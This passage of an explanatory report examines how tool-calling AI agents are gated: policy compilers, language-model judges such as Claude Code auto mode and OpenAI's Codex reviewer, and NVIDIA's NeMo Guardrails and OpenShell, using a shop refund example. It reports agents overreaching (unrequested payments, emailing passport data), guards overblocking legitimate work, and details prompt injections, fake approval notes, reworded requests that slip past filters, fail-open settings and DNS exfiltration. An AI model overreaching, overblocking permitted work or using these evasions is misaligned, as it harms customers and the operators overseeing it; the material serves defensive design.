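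With a different agent, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 cases and moved $41,250. Of that, $40,000 went out in four payments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. NOMOS required the user to have requested the change, but it treated any payment to a known payee as requested. Yu and colleagues say that closing the gap would take a condition tying each payment to a request for that payment, which they haven't tested.

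In a travel task, Llama emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address that the user had named for another purpose. The written policy forbade sending such details to addresses the user had not named, so it allowed this email. The compiler had translated the policy correctly, but the policy was too weak. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own system, if a policy omits a condition, "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent".

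Attackers can also manipulate the facts a rule relies on. If a bank's policy trusts everyone in the transaction history, a stranger can get into the history by sending the customer a small payment, much as Blue41's tester sent €0.02 to a Bunq customer. AgentDojo can't test this, because its attackers can only edit the text of existing records. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy specify the direction and age of the transactions that count, or require the customer's confirmation. For example, a bank could trust only people the customer has paid.

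## Language models as judges of tool calls

Suppose the shop's manual lets the agent give store credit instead of money, but only after the customer has seen a summary and agreed to the amount. She agrees in the chat, perhaps by writing "yep, that works". A policy engine like Cedar evaluates fields such as amounts and dates, so it can't check her agreement unless other software records it in a field.

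A model judge is a language model that reads a proposed tool call, usually with the rules and the conversation, and decides whether the call may run. It can recognise "yep, that works" as agreement. But it makes mistakes, and the text it reads can mislead it, so people disagree about how much it should decide.

### Google's semantic governance

Google Cloud sells a service called semantic governance, in which administrators write the rules as English sentences. One of its examples is "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less". A language model interprets the sentence each time the agent proposes a call, and Google does not translate it into a policy language.

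If the shop used this service, a refund would go through these steps:

1. The agent's model returns a response containing a refund call, and Google's gateway intercepts it before the agent's program receives it.
2. The gateway looks up the rules for this agent and sends them to the judge with the call and the chat history.
3. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for.
4. The judge checks whether the call complies with the rules.
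5. If the call passes both checks, the response continues to the agent. Otherwise, the gateway replaces the call with a denial and a reason in plain English, which the agent can explain to the customer.

Step 3 is an intent check. In Google's example, a user asks for a summary of her calendar and the model proposes sending an email, so the judge rejects the call. An intent check would probably also stop the refund on order 3908, because the customer had asked about her kettle. But if a fraudster typed "refund order 3908", the call would match the request. The check compares the call with what the user wants, so the shop still has to establish what the user is entitled to.

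The wording of a rule affects how the model applies it. Google Cloud therefore advises administrators to state exact limits, leave out phrases like "try to avoid", and make sure rules don't contradict each other. Cedar's tools, by contrast, can prove that two rules conflict. Google Cloud also lets administrators test rules in a mode that evaluates calls without blocking any.

Another of Google's sample rules blocks automatic refunds above $75. This is a poor use of a language model, because Cedar can compare two numbers faster and without error. Google also suggests a better use, which is checking that someone has verified the approvals before the agent submits an invoice. Google says semantic governance complements access control and "doesn't override or replace" it. Companies still need permissions, rate limits and network security.

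### Error rates of two deployed judges

Google's overview gives no error rates, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published some for the judges in their coding agents.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that replaces most requests for the user's approval. Claude Code can read files, and edit files inside the project, without the judge. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through a fast first stage that leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision.

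| | Ordinary calls blocked, of 10,000 | Overreaching actions missed, of 52 | Synthetic data leaks missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action overreaches when it goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting branches on a shared server after a request to "clean up old branches". The second stage removes most of the wrongful blocks but lets more bad actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly range from about 9 to 30 percent.

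In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied and hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history. A shop's judge could make the same mistake by treating a customer's "just sort it out" as agreement to store credit.

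Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the judge with people. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the judge blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

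OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, and a separate reviewer agent decides whether to approve its requests to act outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of these requests in a sample of OpenAI's own traffic. On synthetic tests, it caught 90.3 percent of overreaching actions and 99.3 percent of prompt injections. The prompt injection figure covers three kinds of attack and falls to 90.2 percent when deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses too minor to need blocking.

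Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios against both products, ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against recent Claude models with no judge, so the test provides almost no evidence about Anthropic's judge. It provides better evidence about OpenAI's reviewer, since 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without the reviewer or the sandbox. OpenAI has updated its reviewer since the test.

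Miss rates depend heavily on the test cases. A secondary report, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, describes a stress test in which auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. That figure includes types of action that auto mode doesn't send to the judge, but among the types it does send, the miss rate was still 70.3 percent.

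*Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that high agreement with human reviewers shows that a judge ranks answers as people do, but not which errors it misses. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could identify finished customer service runs in which the agent had falsely reported success. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. Judging a single call before it runs is a narrower task, but a shop's judge would also have to work from long conversations.

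### PolicyGuard

In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) built a judge to help honest agents follow company policy. They divided the airline policy in τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark, into 43 requirements. A program can check 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, from the call's arguments. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on something the agent should have looked up. For instance, before booking a flight, the agent must ask whether the customer wants travel insurance.

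Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into a checklist for each tool that can change something. PolicyGuard then works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a booking. Calls that only look things up skip the judge.
2. The judge receives the call, the full policy, the checklist for the booking tool and the conversation, including earlier tool results.
3. It marks each item on the checklist as met or not met.
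4. It allows or blocks the call. An unmet item doesn't force a block if the full policy doesn't require it in this case.
5. If it blocks the call, the judge writes the agent one to three sentences about what is missing, such as the question about insurance.

Kang and colleagues used the same model as agent and judge, so the results don't depend on a stronger judge correcting a weaker agent. They also tested ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns the policy into Python checks, which can look up records but can't read the conversation. The table shows the share of the 50 airline tasks that each agent passed in all four trials.

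| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard raised the three scores by 12, 6 and 12 points. ToolGuard lowered Sonnet's score by 14 points because it blocked legitimate work. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, such as a booking, Sonnet passed 13 in all four trials without a guard and only 5 with ToolGuard.

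Nearly all of PolicyGuard's gains came from the other 24 tasks, in which the agent should refuse the customer's request. With PolicyGuard, all three agents passed all of these in all four trials. On the tasks that required a change, the improvement could have been due to chance. Kang and colleagues tested the benchmark's retail and telecom parts only with GPT-5.4. PolicyGuard added just one passed task out of 114 in each, so a shop should not expect gains as large as those on the airline tasks.

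Part of the benefit comes from having a separate judge. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed calls using the same policy and checklist, its airline score rose by 4 points, compared with 12 when a separate judge reviewed them.

### What the judge learns from the conversation

Kang and colleagues also tested a version of the judge that had no checklist and could see the policy, the calls and the tool results, but not the dialogue between user and agent. They ran each of the 26 tasks that required a change four times. None of the 104 simulations succeeded, compared with 26 percent when the judge could read the dialogue. The policy requires the customer's confirmation, which the judge could not find without the dialogue.

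The judge without the dialogue did slightly better on tasks where the agent should refuse, with 99.0 percent of runs correct, compared with 95.8 percent for the judge that had the dialogue. A judge that blocks almost everything will do well on such tasks, so a company should not measure a judge only by the bad calls it stops.

The paper gives a general reason why a check needs the history. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history, and *p*(*H*, *A*) the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. Compared with a check that sees everything, even the best check that sees only *A* has an additional average squared error of

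E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)].

Suppose the agent proposes the same $45 store credit for many customers, half of whom have agreed to it. Given the chat, *p* is 1 for those who agreed and 0 for the rest. Without the chat, the best estimate for every customer is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 each time. More computation on the call can't reduce that error, because the call doesn't include whether the customer agreed.

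### The argument against using a judge as the gate

People who prefer fixed rules can argue as follows:

1. An outsider's text can sway a model judge that reads it.
2. Nothing an outsider writes should be able to sway a gate.
3. Therefore a model judge that reads an outsider's text cannot be the gate.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Testers at OpenAI misled the company's reviewer into approving commands that the user had not approved, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to ever provide deterministic guarantees.

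Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard with a customer who falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, one who falsely claimed to have completed the required steps, and a fake "pre-approved" note in the tool results. The share of refusal tasks that GPT-5.4 passed in all four trials fell from 100 percent to 87.5, 95.8 and 91.7 percent, respectively. With the fake note, forbidden changes got through in 2 of 96 runs, compared with 11 of 96 without PolicyGuard, and the note caused neither of the two.

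A developer can avoid the problem by hiding outsiders' text from the judge. The three judges differ in what they read.

| Judge | User's messages | Agent's messages | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Yes | No | No |
| Codex reviewer | Yes | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning | Yes |
| PolicyGuard | Yes, but it shouldn't rely on the user's claims | Yes | Yes, and it treats them as confirmed |

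Anthropic removes tool results from the judge's input because hostile text usually arrives in them, and it removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the judge to approve an action. The judge therefore can't check whether an identifier in a call came from a lookup or whether the agent made it up. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer does read tool outputs and can occasionally look up missing context itself.

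Anthropic's choice suits a coding agent, because the agent uses the authority of the person typing. In a shop, the person typing may be a fraudster. PolicyGuard's instructions deal with a customer's false claims, but they don't protect the judge from a damage report that arrives as a tool result. A judge that saw neither the customer's messages nor the damage report would have little evidence to go on, so the first premise applies to almost any judge useful to a shop.

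The second premise is about how reliable a gate has to be. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's judge and Anthropic strengthened it, the judge still missed 7 percent of the attacks. If each attempt had an independent 7 percent chance of success, a fraudster who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

Real attempts are not independent, and these attacks were designed to find weaknesses. But fraudsters can make as many attempts as they like in a public chat.

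Outsiders can also influence fixed rules, for example by sending a small payment to get into a bank's list of known payees. But an engineer can list every fact a fixed rule uses and work out who can change each one, whereas nobody can list all the sentences that might persuade a judge.

The conclusion holds for a judge whose approval is enough to run a call, but a judge doesn't need that much power. Let *R* be true when the fixed rules allow a call, and *J* be true when the judge does. The shop can use

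allow = *R* and *J*.

If an outsider persuades the judge, *J* is true and *R* alone decides, so a $620 refund still fails. The outsider might also trick the judge into blocking an honest customer's refund, which is a nuisance but doesn't lose the shop any money. If the shop used "*R* or *J*" instead, a fraudster would need to persuade only the judge.

### Does a condition in the dialogue need a model?

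The case for judges is that fixed rules can't enforce the whole policy either. The condition "the customer agreed after seeing the summary" concerns the dialogue, as do many of the 29 requirements Kang and colleagues identified. If *R* omits such conditions, the rules will allow calls that the policy forbids.

NOMOS, the policy compiler, provides a partial answer. Its gate takes facts from tool results and the user's messages, but never from the agent's claims. When the user confirms, ordinary code records the confirmation, which covers only the next change. The gate decides without calling a language model, and Yu and colleagues measured an average of 3 microseconds per decision. So a fixed rule can use information from the dialogue if software can recognise it.

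The airline policy also requires the agent to list the details before the customer says yes. Yu and colleagues left this requirement out of their hand-written checking rules because software can't verify it. A recorded "yes" doesn't show that the customer saw the right amount.

The rule can also be too rigid. In one run, a booking failed because of badly formatted data, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the customer's "yes" counted only for the first, and the agent transferred the customer to a person.

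Judges can be too literal, even though flexibility is supposed to be their advantage. In one of PolicyGuard's tests, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead". The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked the call because the answer wasn't literally "yes". The agent passed this task in one of four trials with PolicyGuard and in all four without it.

A shop can avoid both problems by showing the customer a summary with a button that says "Accept $45 store credit". The application then records which customer accepted which amount on which order, and a fixed rule can compare that record with the tool call. This works for agreement because the shop can ask for it in a standard form, but not for conditions such as whether the customer is describing damage or has changed her mind.

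### NOMOS against a PolicyGuard-style judge

Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and compared it with NOMOS on the airline tasks.

| | NOMOS | Reimplemented PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed on a single attempt | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks passed in all five attempts | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Average time per simulation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| Judge calls in 250 simulations | 0 | 347 |

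The differences in tasks passed could be due to chance. The judge added 74 percent to the running time. With a local model as the judge, 16.0 percent of tasks passed in all five attempts, significantly fewer than with NOMOS.

Yu and colleagues built NOMOS and tested only a reimplementation of PolicyGuard, but PolicyGuard's own figures also show a substantial delay. Compared with no guard, it added about 40 percent to the average task time with GPT-5.4, 49 percent with Sonnet and 66 percent with Gemini. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, a smaller judge, GPT-5.4 mini, added only about 1 percent, but it cut the improvement in the airline score from 12 points to 6.

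Judges also make factual errors that a simple program would avoid. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review about 160 calls that their hand-written rules had already classified. The judge's verdict differed from the rules' verdict on 77 calls, and in 30 of these the conversation record showed that the judge was wrong. For example, it counted bookings made 23 hours earlier as past a 24-hour deadline.

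Another 43 disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, such as whether one "yes" can cover several changes. A better judge wouldn't settle those, because the company has to decide what its policy means. In three cases the hand-written rules were wrong. One was a refund to a card that the policy didn't allow, and Yu and colleagues added a rule for it. A judge can help find gaps like this in the rules, even if it doesn't decide any live calls.

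PolicyGuard made factual errors too. In one task, its judge accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card covered a $192 fare difference, but the airline's system rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. The judge should have compared the claim with a looked-up balance, or a program should have checked that condition instead.

### Which decisions to give the judge

The coding agents already combine fixed limits with a model judge, which reviews only the actions that the limits can't settle. In an illustration from Trębacz and colleagues, based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay within the sandbox and need no review. The judge approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7.

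A fixed rule that approves too much can also let commands bypass the judge. Some users of coding agents write rules that allow every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. Anthropic ignores such rules in auto mode so that these commands still reach the judge. Auto mode also has "hard denies", actions that the judge should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Hard denies still depend on the judge to recognise the action, so they are less reliable than a network rule that blocks the connection.

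ActGov gives its model a smaller part, since the model only supplies facts and fixed rules make the decision.

For the shop, a sensible division would be:

| Question | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Is the order hers, recent and not yet refunded, and is the amount under $500? | Fixed rules, using the shop's records |
| Did she accept this amount of store credit? | A fixed rule, using the recorded click |
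| Did she ask for a refund on this item? | The judge, from the chat |
| Is she describing damage or a change of mind? | The judge, from the chat and the damage report |

The fixed rules should run first because they take almost no compute, and the language model judge then has to check only the calls they allow. A refund should need approval from both the rules and the judge, and the judge should output a reason whenever it refuses a call.

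The shop also has to decide what happens when the judge doesn't respond. OpenAI reports a timeout to the agent separately from a refusal and explains that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe. The shop could do the same and hold the refund until the judge is available again.

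## NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and OpenShell

NVIDIA publishes two open-source tools for limiting what agents do. NeMo Guardrails sits between an application and its language model and checks the messages that pass between them. OpenShell runs the agent in a sandbox and limits the files it can open and the network requests it can send. Both can stop an agent from using a tool it shouldn't have, but neither has a built-in rule that would block the $480 refund on someone else's order.

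### From scripted dialogue to tool checks

NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails in 2023, when most products built on language models were chatbots. Developers scripted parts of the conversation as flows in Colang, a language NVIDIA created for this purpose. For example, a shop might write a flow that answers any question about politics with a fixed sentence.

A flow can also run Python code. In an example from Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a flow calls a Python function that counts the words in the user's message. If the message has more than 100 words, the bot asks for a shorter one, and the flow ends the turn.

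NVIDIA calls these checks rails. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five types:

- Input rails check the user's message before the model receives it.
- Retrieval rails filter the documents that the application fetches for the model.
- Dialog rails steer the conversation, as in the politics example.
- Execution rails check tool calls, their arguments and their results.
- Output rails check the model's answer before the user sees it.

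Input and output rails are the most common, so a company that uses NeMo Guardrails may not be checking tool calls at all.

The library has two engines for running rails. LLMRails is the default and runs Colang flows. IORails is newer and experimental, and developers have to turn it on. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.21.0 introduced IORails to run safety checks on inputs and outputs in parallel. IORails now also has two built-in checks that LLMRails lacks, one on tool calls and one on tool results. These two checks use ordinary code, without extra model calls.

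### A $620 refund on IORails

Suppose the shop turns on IORails, and the customer with the coffee machine persuades the model to propose a $620 refund.

1. The application sends the conversation and its tool definitions. The schema for process_refund requires an order number (text), an amount (a number) and an order date (text).
2. IORails forwards everything to the model, which returns a call to refund $620.
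3. IORails looks for process_refund among the declared tools and finds it.
4. IORails compares the arguments with the schema. All three are present and have the right type.
5. IORails passes the call to the application, which pays the refund.

This is capability gating plus a check on the form of the arguments. The shop can stop the refund by writing its limit into the schema:

```
"refundAmount": {"type": "number",
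                 "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "exclusiveMaximum": 500}
```

The call now fails at step 4. IORails blocks the response, and the customer sees "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." The $4,500 kettle refund fails the same way. The $480 refund on order 3908 still passes, because the schema accepts any text as an order number. A refund on a 100-day-old order and a second refund on the same order also pass. A schema can limit the values in a call, but it can't check them against the shop's records.

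The application can do that lookup itself, because it declares the tools afresh with each request. If the customer who is signed in has two orders, the application can list them as the only acceptable values:

```
"orderId": {"enum": ["4471", "4385"]}
```

IORails would then block a refund on order 3908. This does check the customer's role, but the application first has to read her login and find her orders. The tool definitions also have to come from the shop's server, because if they came from the customer's browser, she could declare a higher limit for herself.

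Developers can also declare tools in the configuration file, and IORails adds these to the tools it accepts. A shop that uses one configuration for both customers and staff should therefore keep the price-changing tool out of that file.

IORails blocks any call that passes arguments to a tool declared without parameters. This suits the refund function that the application ties to the order the customer has picked. For tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, IORails checks only the tool's type, not its arguments.

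IORails can stream the model's text to the customer as it arrives, but it holds back tool calls until it has received the whole response and checked them, so the application never receives a call that IORails later blocks. The tool checks work only with the message format of OpenAI's Chat Completions service, so a shop whose agent connects through Anthropic's or Google's own format can't use them yet.

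### What the check on tool results covers

Each tool call has an identifier, and the application returns the tool's result with the same identifier. IORails blocks a result that has no identifier, matches no earlier call, answers a call that already has a result, or gives the wrong tool name. These rules catch mix-ups in the application's code, such as returning an order lookup's result for a refund call.

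They don't catch the prompt injection in the damage report. The report is the result of a real call to read an attachment, so it passes with the line about order 3908 intact. IORails checks the form of a result but doesn't check whether its content is safe.

The check also relies on the conversation the application sends back with each request. Anyone who can edit that conversation can add an invented call and a matching result. If the shop kept the chat history in the customer's browser, the customer could insert a fake lookup that appeared to find a manager's approval. NVIDIA states that the check establishes consistency within one request, not where a result came from, so the shop should keep the history on its own server.

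The default engine, LLMRails, treats tool results as trusted and doesn't run input rails on them. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* demonstrates the problem using a tool that looks up a client's identifier and returns "BOMB ME". The model typically repeats the phrase to the user when only input rails are on, but the library blocks the answer if output rails are on too.

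NVIDIA therefore strongly recommends output rails, but they would do little to protect the shop. The output rail in the demonstration uses a language model to check whether the answer contains abusive, explicit or otherwise harmful content. An injected instruction to refund order 3908 leads to a tool call with an ordinary order number and amount, so this check would find nothing offensive.

### What a custom rail can add

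The shop can write its own rail for refunds, using the same pattern as the flow that counts words. Before the refund runs, the flow would call a Python function that does the following:

1. It reads the proposed order number and amount.
2. It gets the customer's identifier from the application, which took it from her login.
3. It looks up the order's owner, date and earlier refunds in the shop's database.
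4. It returns "blocked" if any of these breaks the shop's rules, and the flow stops the call.

Such a rail can check role, scope and context together. NeMo Guardrails runs the function, but the shop has to supply the rules and the facts. If the shop is writing this code anyway, it could put it in the refund function instead.

Adding a custom rail may also turn off the built-in tool checks. IORails accepts a configuration only if it supports every rail and flow the configuration contains. Version 0.24.0 extended that support to most of the library's built-in rails, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. However, IORails is unlikely to support a flow that the shop has written in Colang. The whole configuration would then run on LLMRails, without the checks on tool names and schemas.

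Red Hat, which includes NeMo Guardrails in its AI platform, suggests another arrangement for applications that need tool calling. The application sends one request to the model and a separate request to the guardrails, which return a verdict without generating any text. This leaves the model's response unchanged, but the application has to enforce the verdict, so the guardrails have no effect if a programmer forgets the second request or ignores the verdict.

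### How OpenShell confines an agent

OpenShell, which NVIDIA introduced in 2026 as an early preview, runs checks without the application having to request them. A program called the supervisor applies the file and process limits, then launches the agent as a restricted process. The agent's ordinary network traffic goes through a proxy, which consults the Open Policy Agent engine. The limits also apply to any code the agent writes and any program it starts.

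The current overview from NVIDIA describes four layers of protection:

| Layer | What the rules control | Can they change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Which directories the agent can read or write | No |
| Process | Which user account the agent runs under, and which dangerous system calls the sandbox blocks | No |
| Network | Which programs can contact which addresses, and with what kinds of requests | Yes |
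| Provider credentials | Which addresses receive the shop's real keys and passwords | Mostly, but a new environment variable requires a new process |

To change the file or process rules, an operator has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one. Changes to network rules take effect in a running sandbox, and OpenShell closes connections that the agent opened under the old rules.

An earlier version of NVIDIA's overview listed model access, rather than credentials, as a layer. That layer's rules sent the agent's language model requests to chosen services, and operators could change the rules at run time. In the current overview, network rules and profiles of approved providers limit model access instead.

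The credentials layer keeps the payment key hidden from the agent, which a sandbox alone does not do. The agent receives only a placeholder, and the supervisor substitutes the real key after the request has passed the network rules. The supervisor sends the key only to addresses linked to the key's provider, even if the network rules let the agent contact others. Because the agent never sees the key, it can't leak it, but the supervisor will attach the key to any permitted request to those addresses, including one that injected text caused.

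### The same refund on OpenShell

Suppose the shop offers its tools through an MCP server and runs the support agent in OpenShell. Based on the examples in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the network rule might look like this:

```
shop_tools:
  endpoints:
    - host: tools.shop.example
      port: 443
      path: /mcp
      protocol: mcp
      enforcement: enforce
      rules:
        - allow: {method: initialize}
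        - allow: {method: notifications/initialized}
        - allow: {method: tools/call, tool: lookup_order}
        - allow: {method: tools/call, tool: process_refund}
  binaries:
    - path: /usr/bin/python3
```

The first two "allow" lines permit the messages that open an MCP session, and the other two permit two tools. The last line names the program that may use those tools.

| What the agent tries | Result |
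|---|---|
| Change a price, using another tool on the same server | Blocked, because no rule allows that tool |
| Upload customer records to an unknown address | Blocked, because no rule allows that address |
| Call process_refund with curl, a command-line program | Blocked, because the rule doesn't list curl |
| Refund $620 on the coffee machine | Allowed |
| Refund $480 on order 3908 | Allowed |

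Both refunds go through because OpenShell matches the name of an MCP tool but not its arguments. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* states that "allowed tools accept all argument payloads by default." This limitation comes from OpenShell's rules, not from where it runs. Docker's *MCP policy reference*, for example, describes Cedar rules that can read a tool's arguments, including the amount in a call to approve an expense.

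If the refund service were an ordinary web service, OpenShell could check the type of request, the path and any values in the web address. But these rules don't examine the body of the request, which usually contains the refund amount. OpenShell can also let the agent connect to the order database, but it doesn't fully parse SQL, so it can't reliably tell a lookup from a deletion. Blocking deletions would require a database login with limited permissions.

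OpenShell identifies the program making a request, not the person the agent is working for. The kettle customer and a fraudster both reach the refund tool through python3. If the agent writes and runs its own Python code, OpenShell also identifies that code as python3, and the code can call process_refund without any message from the model. NeMo Guardrails would miss such a call because it checks only what passes between the application and the model.

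### Reading the content of a request

OpenShell can check content through middleware, a separate service written by the organization using OpenShell. The middleware runs after the network rules have allowed a request and before the supervisor adds any credentials. According to NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware*, it can allow, block or change both the request and the reply.

The shop's middleware could block any refund of $500 or more. It could also scan a damage report for instructions before the agent receives it, although it will miss some. To check who owns an order, the middleware would need to identify the customer the agent is serving. For that, either the application would need to attach the customer's signed token to the request, or the shop would need a separate sandbox for each customer.

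Middleware can't inspect raw network connections, encrypted traffic that OpenShell is configured not to decrypt, or the body of a compressed reply. NVIDIA expects to change how middleware services communicate with OpenShell in future versions, so the shop will probably have to update its code.

NVIDIA's announcement overstates what OpenShell prevents when it says an agent cannot "leak credentials or private data, even if compromised". The claim is reasonable for credentials, which the agent never holds, but not for private data. An agent allowed to message a courier can include a customer's payment history in the message. NVIDIA's policy guide also warns about rules that permit native network connections to every name under a domain. A compromised program can hide data in the names it looks up. For instance, a lookup for "card-4929.example.com" sends those digits to whoever runs the domain's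 name server, even if no connection follows.

OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal logic to compare a policy's permissions with a boundary set by the operator, much as Cedar Analysis compares two versions of a policy. If the policy allows too much, the prover gives a concrete action that crosses the boundary. For example, it could show that the support agent has access to a payroll server. It can't find a missing refund limit, because OpenShell's MCP rules can't express one.

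### Settings that remove a check

A check can be strict whenever it runs and still fail to run. The IORails tool checks fail closed at run time. But each check has a name that the developer must enter exactly in the configuration file:

```
rails:
  tool_output:
    flows:
      - tool call validation
```

If the developer misspells the name as "tool call validaton", the library treats the configuration as one IORails can't run and switches to LLMRails. The application starts and answers customers as usual, but neither tool check runs. The only sign is a warning in the log. The same thing happens if the developer enters a correct name twice or puts it in the wrong section. The configuration fails open, however carefully the check itself is written. Anyone who relies on the tool checks should use NVIDIA's require_iorails=True setting, which raises an error instead of switching engines.

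Both NVIDIA tools have other settings that can quietly weaken or remove a check, and so does Red Hat's platform:

| Setting or fault | What happens | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| A request to IORails includes an option that turns off a tool check | The check doesn't run for that request | Let only the shop's server set the options |
| An OpenShell network rule uses "audit" | OpenShell logs forbidden requests and lets them through | Use "enforce" |
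| OpenShell's file protection uses "best_effort", the default, on a system whose kernel lacks the feature it needs | OpenShell logs a warning and starts the agent without that file protection | Use "hard_requirement", which stops the sandbox from starting |
| Red Hat's MCP gateway lacks the plugin that connects it to NeMo Guardrails | The guardrails are not active on tool calls, and a status field reads "false" | Monitor the status field |

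OpenShell's default for file protection suits someone trying it out on a laptop, where a refusal to start would be annoying, but it is a poor default for a company that has told its auditors the agent can't read certain files. Red Hat's gateway connection is a preview that Red Hat doesn't recommend for production.

OpenShell is stricter about faulty network rules. If a running sandbox receives an invalid policy, it blocks new outbound traffic until a valid one arrives. An operator can choose to leave the last valid policy in force instead, which keeps the agent working but may preserve a permission the operator meant to remove.

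NeMo Guardrails has also had checks that passed when they should have failed, several of which NVIDIA fixed in version 0.24.0. The service that checks messages on request used to return a pass when the requested type of rail couldn't run on them, and it now returns an error. The library had also treated some unreadable verdicts from its content-safety models as passes. The same release made rails return "allow", "block" or "transform" explicitly. Previously, the library inferred the decision from a true-or-false value or a number.

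The shop would find most of these faults by regularly making test calls that should fail, like the dummy refund suggested for Microsoft's toolkit. It needs a separate test for each check, such as a call to an undeclared tool or an attempt to open a forbidden file.

### Role, scope and context in the two tools

The two tools work best on different parts of the problem. OpenShell can block other routes to the payment service. It can also restrict the agent's model traffic to a server running NeMo Guardrails, so the agent can't skip the server's checks by contacting a model directly. The shop still needs its own code, preferably in the refund function, to check the order's owner and history.

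| Condition | NeMo Guardrails, built-in tool checks | NeMo Guardrails, custom rail | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Not checked, though the application can declare different tools for each user | Checked if the shop's code receives the user's identity from the login | Identifies the program, not the customer |
| Scope: tools | Only declared tools | Any rule the shop writes | Only permitted addresses, types of request and MCP tool names |
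| Scope: arguments and amounts | Only limits written into the schema | Any rule the shop writes | Not checked for MCP tools without custom middleware |
| Context | Only whether each result matches an earlier call | Order date, owner and earlier refunds, if the code looks them up | Not checked without custom middleware |

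## Refusal, human approval and what the agent does next

When NVIDIA's IORails blocks the $620 refund, the customer sees "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." She doesn't learn that the amount was the problem or that a manager could approve the refund. A better check would refer the decision to a person, or refuse with a reason and a way to comply.

### Allow, ask or deny

Agentao is open-source software for running agents inside another application. As Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe it, a function gives one of three answers to each proposed call:

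*D*(*t*, *a*, Σ, *P*) ∈ {allow, prompt, deny},

where *t* is the tool, *a* its arguments, Σ the state of the run and *P* the policy. "Prompt" means that the software asks a person. The function works through the policy in a fixed order:

1. It denies anything that its built-in safety checks forbid.
2. If the run is in read-only mode, it denies any tool that changes something.
3. It denies the call if a restriction set for this run matches.
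4. It looks for a matching rule from the user or the application, and the first match decides the answer.
5. It does the same with the rules for the current mode.
6. If nothing has matched, it prompts if the tool's definition requires confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

The shop could write rules at step 4 that allow customer refunds under $500, prompt a manager about those from $500 to $2,000, and deny anything higher. The $620 refund would then go to a manager. Unlike in Cedar, the order of these rules matters. Step 6 is also looser than Cedar's default, because a new price-changing tool with no rule and no confirmation requirement would run. The shop can prevent this by ending its rules with one that denies everything else.

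In one of the paper's examples, a support agent may send a reply to a customer only if its confidence score is at least 0.9. But the model supplies that score as an argument, so injected text could lead the model to write 0.95. A score from separate software would be safer.

IBM's open-source agent CUGA, which calls tools by writing code, refuses requests and asks for human approval in separate steps. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user asks CUGA to delete every contact in a customer database. A check called Intent Guard detects the request and ends the run before the request reaches the agent. An attacker then rewords the request and gets past Intent Guard, which matches keywords and similar meanings. The agent writes code to delete a database. CUGA scans the code for calls to sensitive tools,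 finds one, and pauses until a person approves. Rewording the request doesn't help the attacker at this step, because the scan looks at the code.

Companies can also configure CUGA to approve automatically. The approval step then works as an ordinary "allow" rule, and nobody reviews the call.

### When a refusal looks like a fault

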